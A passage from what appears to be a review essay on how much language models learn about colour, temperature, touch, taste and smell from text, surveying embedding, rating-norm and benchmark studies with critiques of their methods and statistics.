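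How much the objection matters depends on the question. Hex codes are part of the text that models learn from, so they count if we are asking whether a model can learn the structure of colour from text at all. But results that depend on hex codes are very little evidence about whether the way people talk about things like sunsets and bruises carries that structure.

### Descriptions like "rotten meat red"

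In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023) collected almost a million colour descriptions, such as "rotten meat red" and "chewed bubblegum pink", from a website where anyone can name a colour. They then trained a linear mapping to predict each colour from the embedding of its description.

Each description had its own embedding and its own colour, so this test avoids the problem with the 0.76 score, where the embeddings of the chips already contained information from human viewers. The scores were much lower. With BERT, the mapping scored 0.401 for descriptions with a colour word and 0.381 for those without one. Scores also fell as the descriptions became more subjective. But these descriptions are harder than single colour words, so removing the survey can't explain the whole drop from 0.76.

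The same models did much better when they had to compare two descriptions. After reading some examples, they filled in the missing word in sentences such as "rotten meat red is ___ than ripe red pepper". There were 81 possible answers, and the models often ranked the right one (here, "darker") first, even for very subjective descriptions. Favouring common answers like "darker" and "lighter" could account for some of this score. Still, the result suggests that the models had learned more about the colours than the linear mapping could extract.

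*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) examined embeddings more closely in six open models. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, and five are text-only. The study used about 8,500 plain colour descriptions, such as "dark green", in ten languages, and about 21,000 inventive ones, such as "garden's darkest night", in six languages.

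They measured structural alignment with centred kernel alignment, which compares two tables of similarities, one from the model and one from CIELAB. It subtracts the averages from each table, scales the tables so that identical ones score 1, then multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. Unrelated tables score about 0.

The scores for both sets of descriptions were between 0 and about 0.2. They were highest in the early layers, usually between layer 0 and layer 6, and had fallen by about 80% by the final layer. Layer 0 is the embedding, before any further processing, and these models have between 26 and 42 layers.

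Alignment was much higher for plain English descriptions that contained a basic colour word, such as "red" or "blue". The table shows each text-only model's highest score across its layers, followed by its score at the final layer.

| Model | With a basic colour word | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.41, falling to 0.09 | 0.10, falling to 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.40, falling to 0.16 | 0.10, falling to 0.06 |
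| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36, falling to 0.13 | 0.09, falling to 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.37, falling to 0.07 | 0.09, falling to 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31, falling to 0.06 | 0.07, falling to 0.03 |

The first row is less reliable than the others because it is based on only 27 descriptions with a basic colour word and 27 without. The other rows use 2,916 and 1,761 respectively.

Loyola and colleagues conclude that basic colour words give a model's embeddings most of their perceptual structure. But shared words could produce part of the effect. The researchers represented each description by averaging the embeddings of its tokens. "Bright red" and "dark red" both contain "red", so their averages are similar whatever embedding "red" has, and the two colours are also fairly close in CIELAB. "Dull teal", by contrast, shares no word with most other descriptions. For Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the highest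 scores with basic colour words were at layer 0, where a description's embedding is just this average. A useful control would give each word a random embedding and average these in the same way. Loyola and colleagues say that random baselines scored near zero, but this addresses the concern only if the baselines gave each word its own random embedding.

The fall towards the final layer doesn't show that a model has lost information about colour. The last layers prepare the next-token prediction, and what comes after "a bright red" depends more on grammar and context than on how close red is to orange. Information from earlier layers may already have influenced that prediction.

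Loyola and colleagues also compared embeddings of the same colours in different languages. At layer 0, these embeddings had an alignment of 0.56 to 0.71 with each other, much higher than their alignment with CIELAB. The researchers argue that the models have learned how languages describe colours rather than how colours look. But these aren't clear alternatives, since one likely reason languages describe colours similarly is that their speakers have similar eyes.

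### Does the alignment affect what a model can do?

To test whether the alignment has any practical effect, Loyola and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read facts about colours from each layer. A classifier using layer 6 of Mistral told warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers report that accuracy was highest where alignment with CIELAB was highest, but in their figures for English descriptions, Mistral's alignment was highest at layer 0.

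The study's main statistic is a correlation of 0.70 between a layer's alignment with CIELAB and its accuracy at telling warm colours from cool ones, for one model, Llama, on one set of descriptions. It is one of 120 correlations calculated across different measures, tasks, models and datasets, of which only 15 (12.5%) were statistically significant. About six would be significant by chance at the usual threshold if there were no relationship, and the tests overlap too much to count as 120 separate pieces of evidence. The correlations averaged 0.38 in absolute value. The study therefore gives only weak support for the idea that layers arranged more like CIELAB are better at colour tasks.

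Loyola and colleagues list other limits. Centred kernel alignment doesn't always agree with other measures of similarity, and its values depend on a setting that they chose using only one rule. When they used only the last token of each description instead of an average, the alignment almost disappeared in Mistral but increased slightly in Llama and Qwen.

### Why the results look so different

GPT-4's correlation of 0.84 seems to contradict the scores of about 0.25 for BERT. Part of the gap comes from the measures. For data that follow a normal distribution, a Kendall's tau of τ corresponds to a Pearson correlation of

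r = sin(π × τ ÷ 2)

A tau of 0.25 is therefore roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.38, which is still well below 0.84 and below the 0.6 that even GPT-3 exceeded.

A bigger reason is that ratings and embeddings measure different things. An embedding contains everything a model uses about a word, including its grammar, how formal it is and what else it can mean. "Scarlet" and "red" are similar in colour, but "scarlet" is much rarer and appears in different phrases. Comparing whole embeddings counts all these differences. Asking a model how similar two colours are directs it to compare only the colours, and the three examples in Marjieh and colleagues' prompt also showed it how to use the scale.

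The 2023 study by Loyola and colleagues is the best evidence for this explanation because it used the same models and descriptions for both kinds of test. The models' embeddings matched the colours poorly, but the models were good at identifying which of two colours was darker. So a weak match between embeddings and CIELAB is not good evidence that a model lacks relational knowledge of colour.

The choice of words also affects the results. Marjieh and colleagues used codes or names for 14 vivid colours, which are easy to tell apart. Many of the descriptions in Loyola and colleagues' studies would be hard for a person to match to a colour. For example, "Garden's darkest night" could describe a green, a blue or a black. A model may score poorly on such descriptions because they give little information about the colour.

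GPT-4 is also larger than BERT and learned from far more text. But newer text embeddings seem to contain a clearer pattern too. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found hints in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that one of OpenAI's embedding models arranges colours in a cycle of hues. Ordering them by wavelength would instead put violet and red at opposite ends of a line.

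### Which colour is justice?

People associate colours with many things besides coloured objects. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024) tested whether GPT-4 had learned these associations. They gave it the hex codes of 71 colours and asked how strongly each went with 70 concepts, from "banana" to "justice". They compared its 4,970 ratings with those of 720 people.

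GPT-4's ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with people's, which rose to 0.69 when ten ratings were averaged for each question. The ratings from two halves of the human group had a correlation of 0.93. GPT-4's correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.93 across concepts. They were close to the human benchmark for "lion" but well below it for "boat".

GPT-4 did worse on abstract concepts, apparently because their colour associations are less specific. People associate "carrot" strongly with a few shades of orange, whereas their associations with "leisure" are spread over many colours. When Mukherjee and colleagues accounted for specificity, whether a concept was abstract made no significant difference. By contrast, *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (2024), which used data from people in Japan, suggests that models may have difficulty with abstract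 or subjective words. In that study, newer models matched people's associations more closely overall but remained relatively weak on words for emotions and impressions, such as "old fashioned".

The hex-code objection has less force here. A model can use arithmetic to work out that two reds are similar, but it has to learn from its training data that people associate them with love. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that text contains an unusual source of such information, the code for web pages and drawings, which often puts hex codes near words that describe what the reader will see. The code for a drawing of a carrot, for example, might include both the word "carrot" and the hex code for orange. But GPT-4 was also trained on images, so the study doesn't show how much the model learned from text.

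The version published in *Cognitive Science* in June 2026 adds a practical test. The researchers used GPT-4's ratings to choose colours for charts and asked people to work out what each colour stood for. People could interpret the charts, and some of GPT-4's palettes worked better than palettes based on human ratings.

### Models that receive the colour itself

Image-trained models don't have to rely on words or codes, but they still make mistakes about colour. *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (Yue, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the leading models in April 2026. In one task, a model saw three patches of colour and judged whether the first differed more from the second or from the third. GPT-5.4 was right in 22 of 24 cases, and Claude and Gemini in 21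 each. The researchers had left out close calls, so the task did not require especially fine distinctions.

Another task gave the models two copies of a colour chart, one with an unwanted tint. Claude named the tint correctly every time but picked out the untinted chart in only two-thirds of cases. When naming colours, no model gave the expected name for more than three of eight patches in standard daylight. But Yue and colleagues derived the expected names from a colour map and have not yet compared the models with people, who might also disagree with some of those names.

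*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compared the colours people remember for 100 words with the choices of 162 models that match images with text, and found consistent differences.

Finding a pattern in a model's embeddings, as the studies of text embeddings described above did, doesn't show that the model uses it. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether image-trained models use such patterns by changing the embeddings directly. In three open models, they found a direction in the embeddings for each of six colours, and the directions for similar hues were close together. They then replaced the "red" part of a model's embeddings of a photograph with an equal amount of "blue". The model described a red rose as blue, and the rest of its description still made sense.

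Even when a model is given an image of a colour, the name it produces depends partly on its language training. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared four versions of an image-trained model with the same image-processing component but different language models. The versions differed in which colour names they tended to use and how often they used the common ones.

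## What models know about hot and cold

A temperature is a single number, while a colour in CIELAB needs three. But whether something counts as hot depends on what it is as well as its temperature. At 40°C, a cup of coffee is tepid, a bath is hot, and a person has a dangerous fever.

"Hot" involves temperature, which is the same physical quantity in all three cases, and a standard that changes with the object. It also involves a feeling, such as the one you get when you step into a hot bath. Text might teach a model a lot about one of these and little about another.

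### When 40°C counts as hot

Linguists call "hot" a gradable adjective, because things can be hot to different degrees. *Connecting degree and polarity* (2021) summarises a standard account, citing the linguist Christopher Kennedy among others: a sentence like "Mary is tall" is true if Mary's height reaches a degree that the context determines. Kennedy calls adjectives of this kind relative, in contrast to ones like "straight", whose standard is fixed by the end of a scale. For "hot", the rule is roughly

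"x is hot" is true if T(x) > θ(C)

where T(x) is the temperature of x, C is the comparison class (the things the speaker is comparing x with), and θ(C) is the threshold for that class. Suppose the threshold is 55°C for coffee, 39°C for baths and 38°C for human bodies. Then 40°C is hot for a bath or a body but not for coffee. "Cold" works the other way round and applies below a threshold, which leaves room between the two for words like "tepid". Adding "very" moves the threshold further out, as *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky* (2023) explains. That 40°C is dangerous for a person is a separate fact, about what heat does to bodies.

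Speakers usually leave out the comparison class when they use words like "warm". Someone might say "It's warm outside" at 16°C in January without adding "for winter", but the same remark would sound odd at 16°C in July. Tessler and Goodman's *Warm (for Winter)* studies how listeners infer the missing class. A model learning from text must also infer it, and most sentences about hot coffee don't give the coffee's temperature either.

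One thing can be hotter than another without reaching any threshold for being hot. Coffee at 45°C is hotter than a bath at 40°C, even though the coffee is lukewarm and the bath is hot. Wright and Purver, in *The Geography of Temperature Space*, treat temperature as having one dimension, like height, and contrast both with colour. One thing is redder than another if it is closer to a typical red, and it makes little sense to call it redder if neither thing is red. But ice at −5°C is hotter than ice at −20°C, even if "less cold" sounds better.

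### One basin of water, two feelings

In Locke's example, the same basin of water feels cold to a hand that has been warmed and hot to one that has been cooled. So even someone who knew the water's temperature and what usually counts as hot or cold for a basin of water couldn't tell how it would feel without knowing something about the person touching it.

Surveys show the same gap on a larger scale. *From Heat Stress to Perception* (2026) compared people's reports of how hot or cold they felt with heat-stress indices, which estimate the strain that weather puts on the body. The environmental factors that most affected the indices differed from those that most affected people's reports. The important factors also varied between cities, and no single one determined how hot people felt everywhere.

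Writing contains different kinds of evidence about all three parts of "hot". Encyclopaedias, recipes and weather reports give temperature readings directly. The standards for what counts as hot are mostly implicit in how people use the word. Feelings appear only as descriptions, so a text-only model can gain relational knowledge of them by learning what people say about them and when. Like Mary before she sees red, it would still lack experiential knowledge.

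### Is ice colder than steam?

Most tests of models' knowledge of temperature treat it as a physical quantity. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?*, built a benchmark called VEC that includes a task where models pick the colder of two things. They took temperatures from a Wikipedia list and made 422 pairs that differ by more than 10°C, such as ice (0°C) and water vapour (100°C).

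The largest text-only model they tested was OPT-175B, which Meta released in 2022. They gave it two versions of each claim, such as "ice is colder than water vapour" and "ice is hotter than water vapour", and counted the one with the lower perplexity as its answer. Perplexity measures how unexpected a sentence is to a model:

PPL = P^(−1/n)

Here P is the probability the model assigns to the whole sentence and n is the number of tokens. If both versions have the same number of tokens, the more probable one has the lower perplexity. OPT-175B chose correctly 59.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. BLIP, a much smaller model trained on images and captions, got 75.0%.

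The comparison is less clear than those two figures suggest, because Li and colleagues scored the two kinds of model differently. For image-trained models, they compared the embedding of a phrase like "a photo of ice" with that of a phrase describing a hot or cold object. For CLIP, at least, they tried several adjectives and reported the best result, which favours CLIP somewhat. OPT-175B's score also varied by almost nine percentage points depending on the question's wording. The smallest version of CLIP scored only 60.3%, about the same as OPT-175B.

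Li and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on the same captions. A text-only GPT-style model scored 57.7%, and CLIP, which was also trained on the pictures, scored 64.8%. This is better evidence that images help, though the two models were still scored differently. Pictures often show signs of heat. When the researchers gave CLIP frames from a video of ice being heated, it became more likely to match the frames with "a photo of a hot object" as the ice melted.

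OPT-175B was trained only to continue text, not to answer questions, so its perplexities are a poor guide to what a current chatbot would answer. Researchers don't seem to have published results on these pairs for the leading models of 2026. Those models answer much harder questions about physics, so they would probably have little difficulty with the pairs.

A perfect score would show only that a model knew facts about thermometer readings. Li and colleagues chose the 10°C gap so that people could feel the difference, but a gap in degrees doesn't guarantee this, since nobody can tell by touch whether a pan is at 300°C or 400°C. The list also gives ice a single temperature, 0°C, whereas ice from a home freezer is usually near −18°C. And because the pairs use only "colder than" and "hotter than", a model could get them all right without knowing when to call something hot.

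### From degrees to words

Misra and Rayz (2021), in *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, came closer to testing the standard. They used a version of RoBERTa with further training on pairs of sentences, which had taught it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave it a temperature, as in "It is 70 degrees in the living room", and measured how strongly it thought that each of five descriptions followed. They tested 13,410 pairs of sentences in all, in Fahrenheit, in Celsius and with no unit. Two examples, both without a unit, show the pattern:

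| Description | 0 degrees, bedroom | 70 degrees, living room |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 0.956 | below 0.001 |
| Cold | 0.961 | 0.002 |
| Cool | 0.962 | 0.928 |
| Warm | 0.009 | 0.902 |
| Hot | 0.004 | 0.713 |

The model's answers followed roughly the right pattern. But it called a room at 70°F (21°C) hot too readily, and at 50°C, which would be lethal for many people, it favoured "cold" over "hot". This is probably because the number 50 appeared in its training text mostly in descriptions of American weather, where it means 50°F (10°C). When Misra and Rayz gave no unit, the model's answers were closer to its Fahrenheit answers than to its Celsius ones, which they also attributed to American text.

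The model also treated "hot" as roughly "very warm". In fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true, one proposal is that "very" squares the degree of truth. A day that is warm to degree 0.9 is then very warm to degree 0.81, and a day that is warm to degree 0.5 is very warm only to degree 0.25. Misra and Rayz found that the "warm" scores best matched the "hot" scores when raised to a power close to 2. The model had therefore learned from text how "hot" relates to "warm", which is part of the conceptual role of "hot".

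The study is limited as a test of the standard in two ways. Misra and Rayz compared the model with their own expectations, not with people's answers. And although they varied the place, every sentence was about indoor or outdoor air, so the comparison class hardly changed. Putting "40°C" into sentences about coffee, baths and patients would have been a better test.

Current chatbots can explain why 40°C is tepid for coffee and hot for a bath, but that doesn't show they can apply the right standard across many unfamiliar cases, and few studies systematically compare them with people. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested a related skill, turning vague words of degree into numbers. A version of Claude Haiku had to act on instructions containing ten such words, including "moderately" and "drastically", in a simulated allocation task. Its numbers followed the order of the words fairly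 well (a rank correlation of 0.85), but with no further context the ten words produced only five different typical amounts. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes output more random, increased this only to six. The study didn't test temperature words, but if the same were true of them, a model would rank "very hot" above "fairly hot" while blurring finer distinctions.

### Which words have a temperature?

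Another approach is to look for temperature in the embeddings of ordinary words. The neuroscientist Jeffrey Binder and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly they associate the meanings of 535 English words with various kinds of experience. The published list has 65 features, including colour, temperature, pain and several related to emotion and social life.

Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, tested how well embeddings learned from text predict these ratings. For each word, they trained a linear mapping from embeddings to ratings on all the other words, then used it to predict that word's ratings. They compared the predicted ratings on each feature with people's. The average rank correlation was 0.77 for BERT and between 0.69 and 0.77 for older kinds of embedding.

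This avoids the flaw in the 0.76 score that Abdou and colleagues reported for colour. The mapping was never trained on the word it had to predict. When Chersoni and colleagues replaced the embeddings with random numbers, the average correlation fell to −0.01, so the information came from the embeddings.

Embeddings were best at predicting features about thought, causes and social life. They were worse at predicting bodily features, a group that includes temperature, touch, texture, weight and pain. Colour was among the best-predicted visual features. Chersoni and colleagues show the result for each feature as a shade on a chart and give no figure for temperature, so the size of its gap with colour is uncertain. They suggest that text repeats much of the information people get from first-hand experience but lacks some of it.

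The mapping did capture temperature where one would expect it. When the researchers used predicted ratings to identify cooking verbs, the most useful features were taste, temperature and smell, in that order.

But the ratings measure something quite limited. The colour rating measures whether a thing has a characteristic colour, not which colour it is, so a model could predict it for "raspberry" without any information that raspberries are red. Qiu, Hsu and Chersoni (2023) point out in *Collecting and Predicting Neurocognitive Norms for Mandarin Chinese* that Binder's team asked about hot and cold separately but combined them under one temperature label. "Fire" and "ice" could therefore both have high temperature ratings, and a model could predict those ratings without any information about which is hot.

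Qiu and colleagues collected separate ratings for hot and cold for the same words in Mandarin. Their best embeddings reached an average correlation of 0.49 across all features, lower than in English, and again did best on features related to thought. They reported results for groups of features, so their study doesn't show whether text contains more information about heat than about cold.

### Why blue is cold

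Text also links temperature to colour. People, including those blind from birth, tend to say that red is hot and blue is cold. *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan, 2021) looked for this link in word embeddings.

The method subtracts the embedding of "cold" from that of "hot" to get the direction from cold to hot, then measures how closely each colour word's embedding aligns with it. In an invented example with two numbers per word, "hot" is (3, 1) and "cold" is (1, 3), so the direction is (2, −2). Its cosine similarity with "red", at (3, 1), is 0.45, which places red towards hot. Its similarity with "blue", at (1, 2), is −0.32, which places blue towards cold.

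The researchers did this for nine colour words and 17 pairs of opposites, including cold and hot, unripe and ripe, and calm and angry. They compared the results with ratings by 150 sighted people and 12 people blind from birth. *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, by van Paridon and Lupyan, reports a combined analysis in which a difference of one standard deviation in the embeddings predicted a difference of 0.40 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and 0.33 in blind people's. These figures cover all 17 pairs, of which cold and hot divided the colours most sharply.

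The associations seem to depend on words that link a colour to an adjective, such as "ice" for blue and cold. The researchers first tested whether they came from writers putting the two words together, as in "his lips were blue with cold". They deleted every sentence that contained both a colour word and one of the opposites, about 1% of the text, and trained new embeddings on the rest. This made no meaningful difference. They then asked people to name something that fits both a colour and an adjective, and deleted every sentence containing one of these linking words. The associations became much weaker.

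The linking words seem to matter in themselves, beyond the amount of text lost with them. That second deletion removed 31% of the text, while a different deletion, of sentences containing words close in meaning to the ones being tested, removed 80% and did less damage to the embeddings.

Van Paridon and Lupyan also recorded how far each sentence moved "blue" towards "cold" during training. The thousand most influential sentences contained 447 uses of "cold" and 303 of "blue", but very few contained both. One of the most influential was about cold seaside air and didn't mention a colour. "Blue" and "cold" moved closer together because each appears near words like "sea" and "ice", just as "orange" and "red" can move closer because both appear near "sunset".

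The result is good evidence that models can learn an association from text even when few writers state it, but this association is an unreliable way to judge temperature. The hottest stars are blue and the coolest are red, and a blue gas flame is usually hotter than a yellow candle flame. A model that associates blue with cold has learned how people connect the words. That helps it understand a poem or the markings on a tap, but is of little use for predicting actual temperatures or knowing how anything feels.

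### Predicting how warm people feel

The evidence is weakest on the feeling itself. Marjieh and colleagues tested six kinds of sensation, but warmth was not one of them. A model might explain Locke's basin correctly, but Locke's own explanation has been in print since 1690, so the model could have got its answer from reading about that case.

A more useful test would give a model a description of the weather or a room, and of the people there, and compare its predictions with what those people reported feeling. Engineers already use language models in a similar way, to simulate the occupants of buildings. But *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of models used in heating and air conditioning, says that this work still depends on uncalibrated assumptions about how well a model's responses reflect people's real preferences. Without calibration,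 a simulated occupant's complaint about the cold isn't evidence that a person in the same room would complain.

Even accurate predictions of the reports would be evidence only of relational knowledge. Predicting the reports doesn't necessarily require a language model or any knowledge of words. *From Heat Stress to Perception* describes small neural networks that predict the reports well from survey data.

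### Reading a thermal camera

A thermal camera measures the heat radiation that things give off and turns it into a picture of their temperatures. This gives models trained on images a way to recognise heat. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 such models, including Gemini 3 Pro, with about 55,000 questions about thermal images.

Most models could tell a thermal image from an ordinary one. They did much worse at comparing the temperatures of people's foreheads, noses and chests, or estimating a temperature in degrees. Some gave a stock figure such as 36.8°C, a normal body temperature, relying on relational knowledge about bodies instead of recognising the temperature in the image.

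The models failed partly because they had trouble reading charts. They were given pictures in which colours stood for temperatures, with a bar at the side to show the scale, rather than the raw measurements. Models that couldn't read the bar also did badly on the questions about temperature. Further training on thermal images brought one model, a version of Qwen, close to human performance on several tasks, so the poor scores don't reflect a fixed limit. Such a model learns to read temperatures from an image, which is closer to reading a thermometer than to feeling heat.

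## Touch, taste, smell and movement: where text carries less

Writers often give colours as hex codes and temperatures in degrees, but they have no everyday scale for the smell of coffee or the feel of velvet. A text-only model might therefore learn less about touch, taste, smell and bodily movement than about colour and heat. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing four models' ratings of about 4,442 English words with people's ratings.

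### The rating task

The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated almost 40,000 words. One questionnaire asked how much they experience what a word stands for through each of six senses: sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception (sensations inside the body, such as hunger). Another asked how much they experience it by moving each of five body parts: the legs, the arms, the torso, the mouth and throat, and the rest of the head. Both used a scale from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly).

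For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 words on other qualities. Xu and colleagues used seven of these qualities, including how good or bad a thing is, how exciting it is and how easily people can picture it. They count the seven as non-sensory because the questions don't ask about a particular sense.

Like the ratings that Binder and colleagues collected, these ratings record how much a sense is involved but not what the sensation is like. "Lemon" and "honey" should both get high ratings for taste, although one is sour and the other sweet. Even if a model matched the ratings perfectly, that would be evidence of only a thin kind of relational knowledge.

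The models received nearly the same instructions as the people. The researchers asked them how much "human beings" experience something because asking how much "you" experience it led to replies that the models had no body.

### How close the models came

GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. All four generally matched people's average ratings better on non-sensory qualities than on the senses and movement. GPT-4's rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.93 for how good or bad things are, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm movements.

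People also disagree with each other, so Xu and colleagues measured how well one person's ratings correlated with another's, and how well a model's correlated with a person's. The table shows how often they found no evidence that the model agreed less with a person than another person did.

| Type of quality | Comparisons | Model as close as another person |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory (7 qualities, 4 models) | 28 | 16 |
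| Senses (6 senses, 4 models) | 24 | 4 |
| Movement (5 body parts, 4 models) | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounts for all six successes in the last two rows. It fell clearly short of human agreement on hearing and slightly short on smell, but not on sight, touch, taste or interoception. The other three models fell short on every sense and every kind of movement.

Matching the agreement between two people is a fairly low standard for a model. If each person's rating is a shared opinion plus a personal deviation, and any two people's ratings correlate at r, then a model that always gave the shared opinion would correlate at √r with each person. When r is 0.5, √r is about 0.71, so a model that correlates with people at only 0.5 is well short of the best possible score.

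The researchers also had far fewer pairs of people to compare for each sense (105) than for each non-sensory quality (22,730). Having fewer pairs makes a real shortfall easier to miss, so GPT-4's four successes are less convincing. The models still fell short more often on the senses, where shortfalls were harder to detect, and this strengthens the overall contrast.

Xu and colleagues then compared the similarities between words in the models' ratings with those in people's, treating a word's six sense ratings as its position in a six-dimensional space. The results differed by company, so it is too simple to say that models do worse on the senses and worst on movement. OpenAI's models matched people almost as well on the senses as on the non-sensory qualities, with correlations 0.01 to 0.03 lower, but their correlations for movement were about 0.2 lower. For Google's models, the correlations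 were more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement.

### Did training on images help?

If images helped GPT-4, it should have improved on GPT-3.5 most for the qualities closely tied to sight. In people's ratings, how much they experience a thing by sight has a correlation of 0.69 with how easily they can picture it, but only 0.01 with how much they experience it by taste. Xu and colleagues found that the strength of these ties to sight explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement across the 18 qualities, and 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Touch was among the qualities closely tied to sight, presumably because people can usually see what they touch.

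This is suggestive, but the newer models differed from the older ones in other ways besides their use of images. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. If so, a model doesn't need images to reach GPT-4's level on this task.

Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, tested eight models on the same two sets of norms but left out movement. They also found that models matched people less well on the senses than on other qualities. The three image-trained models, including GPT-4o, were no better than the others at rating how much people experience things by sight.

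### A concept, or a guess about a questionnaire?

On the Lancaster scale, people give "lemon" an average of 4.45 for taste. In the test by Conde and colleagues, GPT-4o gave it 4.49 and Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, gave it 0.01.

Gemma had very likely learned something about the taste of lemons. Unlike Xu and colleagues, Conde and colleagues kept the original wording, which asks how much "you" experience something by tasting. Zero is arguably the right answer for a model without a tongue, so a low score on this task can reflect how a model interprets the question.

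In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on people's sense and movement ratings for 2,358 words, then tested it on 1,572 other words. The structural alignment between its ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Before the extra training, its sight ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, even though it had been trained on images.

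The ratings for the first set of words contain no direct information about the second set. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4o-mini already had much of the relevant information and learned to express it on this scale. Wu and colleagues describe the change as a reorganisation of the model's representations, but they measured only its answers, so they can't distinguish a reorganisation from a better way of answering.

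They also trained a copy of the model on multiple-choice questions about the senses from *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025). This improved its ratings only slightly, much less than training on the questionnaire did.

Newer models rate words more like people do. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 751 nouns and 14 qualities, such as colour, touch, and taste or smell. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.87 between groups of people. Larger models generally did better.

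The models did much worse when Chlapanis and colleagues gave them abstract words, such as "justice", and asked what came to mind. The researchers sorted the answers into four types (sensations and movements, feelings, social matters, and associated words) and checked whether models and people gave each type for the same words. No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.38, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. Models gave more associated words and fewer feelings than people did. They mentioned sensations and movements about as often as people, but for different words.

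Listing associations is arguably closer than rating words to how a concept works in ordinary thought, because the model has to produce a quality without someone naming it first. But training as an assistant also affects what a model lists, and models without that training gave lists moderately closer to people's. The listing task also covered only abstract words, so it doesn't show what models would list for "lemon" or "velvet".

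Ratings also depend on which model produces them. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) collected 74.9 million word ratings from ten open models. They separated each model's general tendencies, such as giving high numbers, from its ratings of particular words. For the five senses they tested, about 14% of the variation came from models rating particular words differently from one another. The average of several randomly sampled answers also matched human ratings slightly better than the model's most likely answer, which Xu and colleagues used by setting the sampling temperature to zero.

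So the rating task does draw on information about what things are like, but a poor score is weak evidence that a model lacks that information.

### Predicting the ratings from text alone

Predicting ratings from embeddings avoids the problem of how a model interprets the question. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings of 3,000 Mandarin words from 378 native speakers. Most of the ratings covered the same six senses and five parts of the body as the Lancaster Norms. They then predicted the ratings from embeddings that Tencent had trained on Chinese web pages and news, which rules out hidden training on images.

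The embeddings covered 2,859 of the words. For each sense and body part, the researchers trained a linear mapping to predict ratings from embeddings, and tested it only on words left out of its training. The results for two words show how it worked:

| Quality | "Breakfast": people | "Breakfast": predicted | "Longing": people | "Longing": predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 3.60 | 3.26 | 1.45 | 2.10 |
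| Taste | 4.50 | 3.04 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Smell | 3.90 | 2.31 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Interoception | 2.95 | 2.37 | 4.15 | 3.61 |

The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the ratings. An earlier group of Mandarin speakers had rated 664 nouns on the same 11 qualities, and their ratings also had an average correlation of about 0.62 with the new ones. The predictions from text therefore matched the new ratings about as well as the earlier human ratings did. The comparison is rough because the earlier study covered fewer words and only nouns, but it suggests that text contains much of what this questionnaire measures.

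The predictions were best for sight (0.78) and worst for taste (0.39). The low score for taste is partly due to the choice of words. More than 80% of the words had taste ratings below 1, because most words don't name food or drink. A rank correlation gives as much weight to the order of "justice" and "Tuesday" as to the order of "lemon" and "bread".

Suppose there are ten words, two for foods and eight for things nobody tastes. A model that ranks the two foods correctly at the top and puts the other eight in random order will average a rank correlation of only 0.49, although it made no mistake that matters. Conde and colleagues found the same pattern in English. For taste and smell, models scored considerably higher on Pearson's correlation, which gives more weight to the few words with high ratings, than on rank correlation. Since Xu and colleagues used rank correlations, their scores for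 taste and smell may also make models look worse than they are.

### What models know about smells

Research on smell itself addresses a more useful question than the rating studies do, because it examines what things smell like rather than whether smell matters to a word. In an early user study called SNIFF AI, people described scents in their own words and a model tried to identify the scents from the descriptions. It succeeded 27.5% of the time and was biased towards a few scents, such as lemon and peppermint.

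*Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, April 2026) tested 21 combinations of models and settings on 1,010 questions in eight categories. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 64.4% overall. The table shows its scores in the six categories where each question has a single answer.

| Task | Score | Guessing |
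|---|---|---|
| Does this substance have a smell? | 92.0% | 50% |
| Which of four words best describes its smell? | 77.7% | 25% |
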